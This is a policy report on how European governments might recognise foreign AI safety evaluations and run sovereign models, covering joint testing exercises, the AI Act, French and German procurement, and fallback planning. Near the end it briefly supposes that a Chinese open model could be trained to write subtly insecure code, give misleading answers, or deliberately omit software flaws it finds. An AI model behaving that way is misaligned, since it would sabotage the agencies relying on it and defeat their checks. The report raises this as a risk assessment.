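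In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, at a meeting hosted by CAISI, and removed the word "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates its work, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, describes CAISI's role in the network partly as advocating for US interests. Any national agency does this to some extent, but a European government considering whether to accept CAISI's results would have to take it into account.

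The network has worked on methods and has not tried to bind its members. In February 2026 the members agreed on some basic practices but left open how much evaluators should share and how closely they should follow a common report template, as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records. In July they completed their first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators to record which model version they tested, who hosted it, whether the safeguards were on and how they graded the answers. Without this information, one government can't judge another's result.

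The guide covers only tests that software grades automatically, such as sets of questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), though it says many of its practices also suit agents. AISI's tests of Mythos were agent tests, so the guide does not yet cover the tests whose results European governments most wanted in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members plan to work on agents next.

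### How far the testers' results differed

The network has run three joint exercises, and the first is the best evidence on whether different institutes get the same answer. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, out of 100:

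| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and their software picked out the final number in different ways. The institutes found this only by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. A government that had accepted Singapore's first figure would have underrated the model by six points.

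The three teams' reading comprehension scores differed because of how they instructed the model, not because of an error. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, whereas the other two gave it basic instructions. All three results were valid, but the Americans came closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the British measured what it did with little help. The gap was nine points on an easy test of a published model, and it could be larger on harder tests, where the tester's skill probably matters more.

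The second exercise, in February 2025, compared how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. The US was not listed as a participant in this exercise or the third.

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest and the first to test agents. One half, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would help with fraud or leak private information. Two other models graded the results, and people then checked the grades. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one grading model disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages, the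 grading models were more lenient than the people. A government that accepts a partner's safety result therefore needs to know whether people or models graded it.

AISI led the other half, on hacking. Testers from the UK, Australia and the AI Office gave two open models challenges from two public collections, Intercode and Cybench, with ten attempts at each challenge. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the choice of collection affected the score far more than any setting the testers changed. The better model solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench, while rewording the instructions changed its average score by at most five or six percentage points. The weaker model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges in some attempts and failed them in others, so a tester who tried each challenge once could easily have misjudged the model.

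These figures are encouraging for recognition because they suggest that institutes can get similar results if they agree on the tasks and make enough attempts. But the three teams shared a basic setup and divided the variations among themselves, so the exercise measured the effect of settings, not whether independent teams would agree. None of the network's exercises covered an unreleased frontier model with its safeguards off, which is the kind of test a small state would most want to leave to somebody else.

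The joint testing exercise gave the AI Office practice. In March 2025 the Office had not yet run a technical evaluation, but by July it was one of the three members that had run the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

### Agreements between pairs of governments

The oldest bilateral agreement is a memorandum that Britain and the United States signed in 2024. IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that the two countries' AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test and would consider exchanging staff. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. They still cooperate on methods and have written a joint paper on how to examine the records of a test. Neither government has announced an end to the memorandum.

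It did not protect AISI's access, however. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already declined to submit another model within the previous month. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (see also *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later.

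The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which concludes that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. If the rest of Europe had relied on AISI's results, any model released in those days might have reached the public before any European government had tested it. The Future Society had warned in 2024 that political shifts or diplomatic tensions could stop institutes from working together, and that relying too heavily on a partner could then be damaging.

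Britain has also made agreements with countries in a similar position. AISI signed one with its Australian counterpart in May 2026, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. In October Britain renewed its partnership with Canada. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, but say only that they are "exploring" coordinated evaluations. They also want compatible standards "to enable recognition" of security practices. This is the closest any of these agreements comes to recognition, though it covers practices rather than test results.

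After AISI published its first Mythos results in April, British technology secretary Liz Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from it and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Since November 2024, the AI Office has had a cooperation arrangement with Singapore that provides for joint tests, but neither the Commission nor the British government has announced an agreement under which the AI Office would accept AISI's findings.

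### What security certification shows

Governments have recognised each other's security tests of ordinary IT products since the late 1990s. The tests follow an international standard called the Common Criteria. The maker of a firewall or smart card pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product, and a national authority, such as Germany's BSI, checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described, while EAL7 requires mathematical proofs about the design.

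About 30 states, including the US and most large European countries, belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Until 2014 they accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. They then lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for products that laboratories had tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed specification that members and industry write together for one type of product. A smaller European group, SOG-IS, accepted certificates at higher levels.

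| Arrangement | Which certificates members accept |
|---|---|
| Global arrangement, until 2014 | Up to EAL4 |
| Global arrangement, since 2014 | Up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 with a collaborative protection profile |
| SOG-IS, most products | Up to EAL4 |
| SOG-IS, smart cards and certain secure hardware | Up to EAL7, from authorities qualified in that field |

An EU certification scheme has been replacing SOG-IS since February 2025. Its certificates are valid in every member state under EU law. The global arrangement is, by its own terms, not legally binding. Its national-security exception lets a state refuse to recognise a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information.

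So recognition has narrowed as the stakes have risen. States accept a foreign certificate for an office firewall but may insist on examining equipment that will carry military secrets themselves. The European group could recognise more demanding evaluations for smart cards because it was small, its authorities had inspected each other's work, and its laboratories compared methods of attack. A state that wants other governments to accept the results of its most demanding AI tests would probably need partners it knows equally well.

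### Which parts of the model suit AI

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, and the certifier decides whether a later change is small enough for the certificate to stand. Developers change AI models much faster than manufacturers change smart cards. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), says that models now update weekly, which is a problem for any yearly certificate. NAAIMES warns that even the same version can behave differently on another company's computers, so test results from OpenAI's own service may not hold for the same model on a commercial cloud.

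Governments could recognise a result only for a stated version, host and set of safeguards, and have the tester repeat a core set of tests after each important update. Repeating a test is much cheaper than building one, as Zero Energy showed. But the developer would have to announce its changes and keep the tester's access open, and AISI has no right to insist on either.

The tester's skill and access are harder to standardise. Two institutes could follow the same guide and still get different results if one had better hackers, or if the developer had switched off the safeguards for only one of them. National accreditation bodies already inspect ordinary laboratories, and these bodies inspect one another through international networks, so that a result from an approved laboratory is accepted abroad. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for extending these networks to AI. For frontier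 models, it might be quicker for institutes to watch each other at work, as Common Criteria authorities do, and to publish what access the developer gave them.

Treating warnings and reassuring results differently would also help. If an institute shows that a model can break into a hardened computer network, other governments can usually believe it, provided they check for mistakes such as the setup error in Zero Energy. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the tester may have given it poor instructions, or something may have broken. In the network's third exercise, the hacking agents ran into faults in their simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A government could therefore act on a warning from any institute that documents its work, but accept a reassuring result only from one with proven skill and full access.

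Secrecy makes such checks harder. If test questions become public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which inflates the next model's scores. Some questions are also dangerous to publish. Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", according to UK AISI, in which evaluators explain their purpose and method but withhold sensitive data on weapons or cyberattacks and ways to defeat safeguards. Estonia would then have to accept a result without seeing the questions. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the two institutes should divide information into categories, sharing some with the network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case. Smart-card certifiers have managed a similar problem for years by circulating a confidential catalogue of attack methods among approved laboratories. This works because the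 group is small, so it would suit a handful of European institutes better than a worldwide network.

Classified findings are the hardest to share. CEPA reports that the US has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, alongside the tests at CAISI. If American intelligence officers learned that a model could disable a type of power-station controller, they might tell Britain and Canada through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes no EU country. A state can still pass on a conclusion without the evidence. The Five Eyes cyber agencies did something similar in June, when they publicly urged organisations to act on the growing cyber risk from AI. Such a warning is enough to justify installing patches faster, which does little harm if the warning proves wrong, but it is a poor basis for banning a model or fining its developer, because the developer could not contest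 evidence it had not seen.

### Relying on Washington's results

CAISI will often see models before any European tester. In May 2026 the US government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A European government that recognised CAISI's results would get information sooner and would no longer have to take the developer's word, but it would depend on the US government instead. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which cut off foreign users in June. The US government also wants American models to dominate world markets, so it would have an incentive to play down a weakness in a product that American companies were selling abroad.

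By Anthropic's account, CAISI's testers praised Fable 5's safeguards despite the June order, which is some evidence that they do not simply say what the department wants to hear. Even if CAISI's results are biased, they are useful as long as European officials are free to disagree with them. Officials should treat the results as evidence to compare with other tests, rather than promise in advance to accept them.

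AISI has less reason to favour American companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Several national institutes, including some testers in the US, already run their evaluations on its free software, Inspect. But after the events of September, recognising British results would also leave Europe dependent on Washington, because AISI can test a new American model only if the US government lets the developer share it.

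### What the AI Act allows

Article 39 is the AI Act's only provision for recognising foreign assessors. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain medical devices and some remote biometric identification systems, but not to general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the manufacturer may need a certificate from an approved assessment organisation, which the Act calls a notified body. Under Article 39, a foreign organisation can do this work if it meets equivalent requirements and its home country has an agreement with the EU.

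General-purpose models fall under a different chapter, in which no outside body issues certificates and the Commission supervises developers directly. So AISI could not clear GPT-6.2 Astra for sale in Europe even if the EU and Britain concluded an agreement under Article 39. Such an agreement would also be hard to get. Britain asked for mutual recognition of tests on ordinary industrial products during the Brexit negotiations, and the EU refused.

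The AI Office can still use foreign results. It could cite an AISI report when it asks a developer for documents or decides whether to run its own test. The Commission could also appoint AISI's specialists as independent experts under Article 92, which requires expertise and independence from developers but has no nationality requirement. They would then test with the Commission's legal powers, which AISI lacks at home. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice could name AISI as one of its outside evaluators.

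*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the AI Office and AISI recognise each other's evaluation results, but that each run its own tests where these need secret information or especially deep access to a model. The Common Criteria states arrived at the same division. It would cover routine tests well but leave out much of what national security agencies want to know.

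They also point out that AISI holds companies' confidential information and the AI Office is a regulator, so developers could become more guarded with AISI if it passed results to Brussels. The Act may not let the Commission share everything with AISI either, because Article 78 allows it to share confidential information with foreign "regulatory authorities" under a confidentiality arrangement, and AISI is not a regulator.

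One way around this would be to ask the developer to consent. OpenAI could allow AISI to send its full results to the AI Office, and the Office could agree not to repeat those tests unless the model changed or new evidence appeared. OpenAI would save time, and the Office's small evaluation team could work on models that AISI had not tested. The Office could not give up its power to run its own tests, and it should not want to, because it would need that power whenever Washington again asked developers to keep a model from the British.

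## Models that European governments can run themselves

A government that wants a model nobody abroad can switch off has to run it on machines it controls. France has gone furthest in this direction. Its armed forces have had a three-year agreement with the Paris company Mistral since December 2025, and the government is giving a million civil servants an assistant that uses Mistral's models. Governments that choose this route usually have to accept a weaker model, and they still run it on American chips.

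### What a foreign company or government could still cut off

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), small language models can run on ordinary computers and large ones on powerful servers. An agency can therefore run a model without a giant data centre, provided it has the model's parameters. It can get the parameters from a European developer or download an open-weight model from the US or China. If it uses a US model that an American company hosts in Europe, the data stays in Europe but the agency never receives the parameters.

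| What the agency needs | European model on state machines | Foreign open-weight model on state machines | US model in a European data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | Keeps running | Keeps running | US developer, cloud company or government can stop it |
| New versions | European developer decides | Foreign developer or its government can withhold them | US developer or government can withhold them |
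| New chips | US government can restrict sales | US government can restrict sales | US government can restrict sales |
| Cloud software | Agency can use its own | Agency can use its own | US cloud company can suspend it |
| Support | European developer provides it | Agency must hire its own experts | US developer can withdraw it |

The entries for a European model are for an agency that holds a copy of it. A ministry that sends its requests to Mistral's website has a supplier that is subject to French law, but Mistral could still close the account.

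All three arrangements depend on American chips, though a chip embargo would affect agencies much more slowly than the order of 12 June. Chips already installed would keep working, so an agency would notice the embargo only when it needed to replace them or wanted to run a larger model. That might give it several years to adapt.

### France's contracts

The French armed forces acquired computers for AI before a model. In October 2024 the armed forces ministry announced what it called Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI (Ministère des Armées, 2024). AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, signed a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025.

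The main contract followed on 16 December 2025. It runs for three years, and the ministry has not disclosed its value, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. It covers the armed services and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Mistral said it would deploy its products "on France's own infrastructure", Marchandon reported for Reuters.

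Army Recognition infers from Mistral's product range that the army will probably use the models mainly for staff work, such as summarising intelligence notes, translating manuals and searching captured documents. This inference is plausible. A headquarters that handles thousands of documents a day can benefit from a model well below the frontier. Mistral and AMIAD are also doing research on robotics and embedded systems, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

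The government then tested an assistant in other ministries from December 2025 to June 2026, with 10,000 licences, according to the Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). The agreement for the trial, the Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), specified the commercial model Mistral Medium 3 or a later version. The model ran on dedicated machines from the French company Outscale under SecNumCloud, a French security label meant to protect cloud services from foreign law and hackers.

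On 16 June 2026, four days after the US order, prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that a million civil servants would get the assistant. He did not want France to "depend on the goodwill of certain partners", according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The justice and interior ministries were also to get access that year to GenIAl, a portal the armed forces already use, to process sensitive data and speed up visa applications. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the state bars its staff from using tools such as ChatGPT.

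| French agreement or project | Date | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus to build AI into weapons, communication and cybersecurity systems | 10 December 2025 | Up to €50 million |
| Mistral models for the armed forces | 16 December 2025, for three years | Not disclosed |
| Trial of the civil service assistant | Until June 2026 | Economy ministry's share: up to €129,849 |
| Assistant for a million civil servants | Announced 16 June 2026 | About €700,000 |

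The last amount comes to 70 cents per civil servant, so it can hardly cover much use of the models. By October the minister responsible, David Amiel, was considering limits on officials' use of AI because paying per token was driving up the bills, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026).

It is also unclear how independent the full version of the assistant will be. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament objected that the government had not said where it would host the assistant. A US order could not easily stop the assistant if it runs on machines like those in the trial, but Washington could still cut it off if it runs on an American cloud, even though the model is French.

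A week after the US order, France's defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest. EU law then allows France to use exceptional purchasing procedures, which she said could take weeks instead of months. The decision covers only AI in systems that enable or suppress the use of force, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), so it would not obviously apply to software that summarises documents. The ministry wants to control "the dependencies to which it consents" rather than eliminate foreign technology.

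### Plattner's dual strategy

Germany has relied more openly on American companies. In 2025 the news agency dpa reported BSI president Claudia Plattner's views under a headline saying that digital sovereignty was unattainable for now. She firmly rejected this. According to heise online's *Digital dependency*, she had said it was "unrealistic" for Germany to do everything itself in the short term. She did not say how long the dependence would last, but her proposals assume that reducing it will take years.

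Plattner and Seiller (2025), in *Achieving digital sovereignty faster*, proposed what they called a dual strategy, in which Germany would build up European suppliers and meanwhile add technical controls to foreign products so that public bodies could use them safely. They considered a sudden, complete switch to European products impossible, partly because there were few European alternatives in AI.

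The BSI was pursuing both parts of the strategy in 2025. On the European side, the German company Ionos was building a separate cloud for the federal government's IT centre, with a pilot due in the first quarter of 2026. The BSI was also planning a sovereign cloud with StackIT, which belongs to the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Clouds like these could host Mistral's models or open-weight ones, where a US order could not directly reach them.

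The BSI was examining with Google whether encryption could make Google's cloud safe for government agencies, and with Amazon how to carry over to the cloud security checks designed for local data centres. It expected results from both projects in 2026. A third project would run Microsoft's cloud software on infrastructure belonging to Delos, a German company, rather than on Microsoft's own, with results due by the end of 2026.

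These controls protect better against spying than against a cut-off, as heise online points out. Encryption can stop an American company from reading a stored file, but not from ending the service. Encryption also suits file storage better than AI, because a model normally needs the plain text of a document to analyse it.

The Delos project comes closest to solving the cut-off problem, because Microsoft cannot simply turn off machines it does not run. But Microsoft could stop sending updates, and a government cloud without security patches soon becomes dangerous to use. The arrangement would therefore give the German government time to move elsewhere. The project would also not include a frontier model, because the model's developer would have to deliver the parameters to Germany, and the US government could treat that as an export.

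heise online asks whether such projects tie Germany even more closely to the American companies. Plattner replies that they teach the BSI how the big clouds work, so it can prepare a move to another supplier and carry it out if necessary. That is a reasonable argument, but the way to prove it would be to move a working federal service to another cloud and measure how long it took.

### The "AI Airbus" and other German proposals

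In July 2026 Plattner published a longer list of proposals, *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, with Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a member of the Bundesbank's executive board, and Kristina Sinemus, the digital minister of the state of Hesse. The paper scores most measures for feasibility and for their effect on sovereignty, based on the three officials' own estimates.

| Proposal | Feasibility (5 = easy) | Effect on sovereignty (5 = high) |
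|---|---|---|
| "AI Airbus" to build a second European frontier model | 3 | 5 |
| Privileged companies in special zones, also to build a frontier model | 1 | 5 |
| German platforms offering commercial and open models side by side | 4 | 4 |
| EU-wide purchasing agreement with European clouds | 3 | 5 |
| EU-wide purchasing agreement with US clouds | 3 | 4 |
| Guarantees of chip supply from the US, China and Taiwan | 2 | 3 |

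The "AI Airbus" would copy the aircraft maker, which began in 1970 as a Franco-German consortium. Two to four countries would each contribute an experienced company and some capital, and the EU would pay the joint company to develop a model. The officials think choosing the countries would be easy, but they score the EU contract and special treatment in public purchasing, the two steps that would bring the company customers, at only 2.

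Only the proposal for special zones expressly includes a model for defence, and that proposal has the lowest feasibility score. The officials acknowledge that a fuller analysis would cover defence in more depth. Their paper therefore offers a European army that wants a model in the next few years little beyond what France already buys from Mistral.

The platform for commercial and open models is less ambitious but more useful in an emergency. It would host the open models itself, so an agency whose American model became unavailable could switch to another on the same platform. The officials also recommend buying American cloud services jointly, which fits the dual strategy. A joint purchase should bring better terms, but it would be risky if agencies stopped maintaining an alternative because of it.

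In December 2025 Plattner and Seiller wrote that AI tools able to break into IT systems on their own did not yet exist. Four months later that was out of date, and Plattner's office was dealing with Mythos. Most of the large measures in the July paper are scheduled for the medium term, but the threat they are meant to address can change in a few months.

### The Commission's June package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the US order, the Commission proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package. It consists of two draft laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), a strategy for open-source software, and a plan for AI in energy.

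The sums are large but are mostly targets for combined public and private investment, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026). They include an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", the EU's name for very large AI computing centres. The open-source strategy would get €2 billion over seven years.

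The Chips Act 2.0 would support advanced chip design and limit permit procedures for the chip industry to 12 months (Jones Day, *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets*, 2026). The EU's proposed cloud act aims to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years (Chandler, *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*, 2026). It would also set four levels of assurance for the cloud services that public bodies buy.

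Observers disagree about what these levels would do. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that no US provider could legally meet the standards, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the proposed act to preserve the status quo. She objects, among other things, that its legal threshold, a contribution to "the preservation of public order", leaves out some public-sector work. Both could be right if few contracts required the strictest level, because American companies could then fail to meet it and still keep most of their business.

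Neither draft law was in force by early December. In November the European Parliament presented a report on the cloud act, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and critics from outside the EU consider the act discriminatory. Even if lawmakers pass the act quickly, it will mainly give European governments safer places to run a model, and they will still need someone to supply a good one.

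### How far behind the alternatives are

In June the best closed model scored only 3.3% higher than the best open one on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) takes this figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Leading models score about 1,500 points, so the gap is roughly 50 points. Under Arena's scoring formula, that means users would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time.

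CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimates that open models lag by about six months, in line with AISI's estimate for cyber tasks. Neither organization gives a separate figure for Mistral. But CEPS writes that the leading open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, so Mistral is probably more than six months behind the best US models.

For office work, independence is worth having answers that users like slightly less often. In hacking and cyber defence, a model that is six months older can fail at tasks a newer one completes. OpenAI's July flagship failed every attempt at AISI's hardest network test, which its September successor passed every time. An agency using a previous-generation model might find none of the most important security flaws, however long it ran the model.

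### Choosing between a stronger model and a controlled one

An agency might have to choose between a stronger American model that is unavailable for 19 days a year, as Fable 5 was from 12 June to 1 July, and a weaker model on its own machines. If a day's work with the stronger model counts as one unit, the agency gets 346 units a year from it. The weaker model is available on all 365 days, so it produces more in total only if a day's work with it is worth at least 0.95 units. The values for the weaker model in this table are assumptions for illustration.

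| Task | Weaker model's value per day | Stronger model alone | Weaker model alone | Stronger model with weaker one as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine analysis | 0.95 | 346 | 347 | 364 |
| Urgent flaw-finding | 0.6 | 346 | 219 | 357 |
| Military planning | 0.8 | 346 | 292 | 361 |

For routine analysis, such as sorting reports or translating documents, the two models are almost equal. The agency can choose by price and document sensitivity, which will often favour its own model. Much of this work can wait, so even an agency that used only the stronger model could catch up after the outage.

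Urgent flaw-finding is different because model quality matters most. The stronger model would have to be unavailable for 146 days a year before the weaker one did better. But the agency cannot choose when it needs help. If it receives 20 urgent warnings a year on random days, the chance that at least one arrives during a 19-day outage is about 66%. The agency should therefore use the stronger model for as long as it can and keep the weaker one ready. The fallback adds only 11 units to the annual total, but it adds them when the agency would otherwise have no model to use.

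Annual totals are a poor guide for military planning, because an army needs its model most in a crisis. In a 30-day crisis that included the whole outage, the stronger model alone would provide 11 units, the weaker one 24, and the combination 26. An outage may also be more likely in a crisis, for example if Washington opposes the army's operation.

The combination scores highest here too, but officers would have to send their plans to American-controlled computers. Secrecy is therefore a better reason than the outage for an army to use its own model for all its planning. It could still use the American one for unclassified work, such as analysing public satellite images, if the developer's terms allow military customers to do so.

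A fallback works only if the agency has prepared it. Staff have to test the replacement on their real tasks, adapt their instructions to it and check that the surrounding software works with it. If the switch took ten days, the weaker model would cover only the remaining nine days of the outage. France's arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to require open architectures, which make it easier to add AI from other suppliers, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Such clauses would also make it easier to replace a model that was no longer available.

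### Cost and thin demand

Lecornu announced an additional €655 million for French AI in June, which the head of the employers' federation MEDEF called insufficient, according to Maddyness. LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September, which the company described as the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Together these sums are less than 1.5% of the roughly €267 billion a year that Monika Schnitzer's expert group estimated a European frontier project would cost.

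This objection is strong against building a European rival to GPT-6.2 Astra, but weaker against running a good existing model. A fallback needs servers, staff and model parameters, which an agency can download or license. Its main drawback is that expensive chips would stand idle for most of the year. An agency can avoid that by using the chips for routine analysis every day and switching them to urgent work when the American model becomes unavailable.

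Weak demand may be harder to overcome. A European developer needs large, regular orders to pay for its next model, and the published French contracts are small. Governments also tend to favour their own companies. France failed to win EU money for Arcadia, a military command-and-control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, because the project seemed too French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). The German defence ministry may be almost as reluctant to depend on a French company as on an American one.

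Private customers could make up some of the difference. La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that Airbus signed an aeronautics agreement with Mistral in May and extended it to cybersecurity in November. Microsoft has also agreed to a deal worth several billion dollars involving Mistral's infrastructure, according to Soumillon's *Microsoft investit plusieurs milliards chez Mistral AI* (2026).

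Such deals could create new dependencies. The member of parliament who asked about the assistant's hosting also pointed out that Mistral's main investors are not European. Investors could influence what Mistral develops next or sell the company to an American buyer, though they cannot switch off a model already running on a ministry's machines. Köhler-Geib and colleagues propose allowing governments to restrict the sale of companies that have received public funding for up to ten years. They give the EU version of this idea a feasibility score of 2.

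### The need for US chips

Köhler-Geib and colleagues concede that no government will have a fully independent chip supply chain in the medium or long term. A sovereign model on Nvidia chips is arguably only partly sovereign, but it still gives a government time to respond to an embargo. Governments can gain more time by keeping spare chips and choosing models that run on older ones.

The three officials also want to map where other countries depend on Europe and use the results to negotiate guarantees of supply. This plan would face the same doubts about Europe's leverage as the attempt to trade European assets for access to US models.

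### Doubts about Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are often Chinese, which makes them a tempting fallback. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of such models a security risk. The Record reports that they want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years. They also want the US to develop more open models of its own, so they have a commercial interest as well as a security concern. If Congress followed their advice, a European defence company that used a Chinese model might have to remove it before working on an American contract.

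A European agency can prevent the model from sending documents to China by running it on machines with no internet connection. But the developer could still have trained the model to write subtly insecure code or give misleading answers about certain subjects, and there is no reliable way to find every such fault by examining the parameters.

CEPS warns that Chinese models have weaker safeguards against misuse. This is a serious defect in a public chatbot, but it matters less for a cyber defence team, because a stricter model might refuse the team's legitimate requests.

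The risk also depends on whether somebody can check the result. When a model reports a software flaw, an engineer can try to reproduce it, so a false report wastes time but does little damage. The agency would still need other tools, because the model could deliberately leave out a flaw. Checking a military plan or thousands of lines of new code is much harder. An agency could therefore reasonably use an isolated Chinese model as an extra way to find flaws, but not for military planning or for writing the software that runs a power grid.
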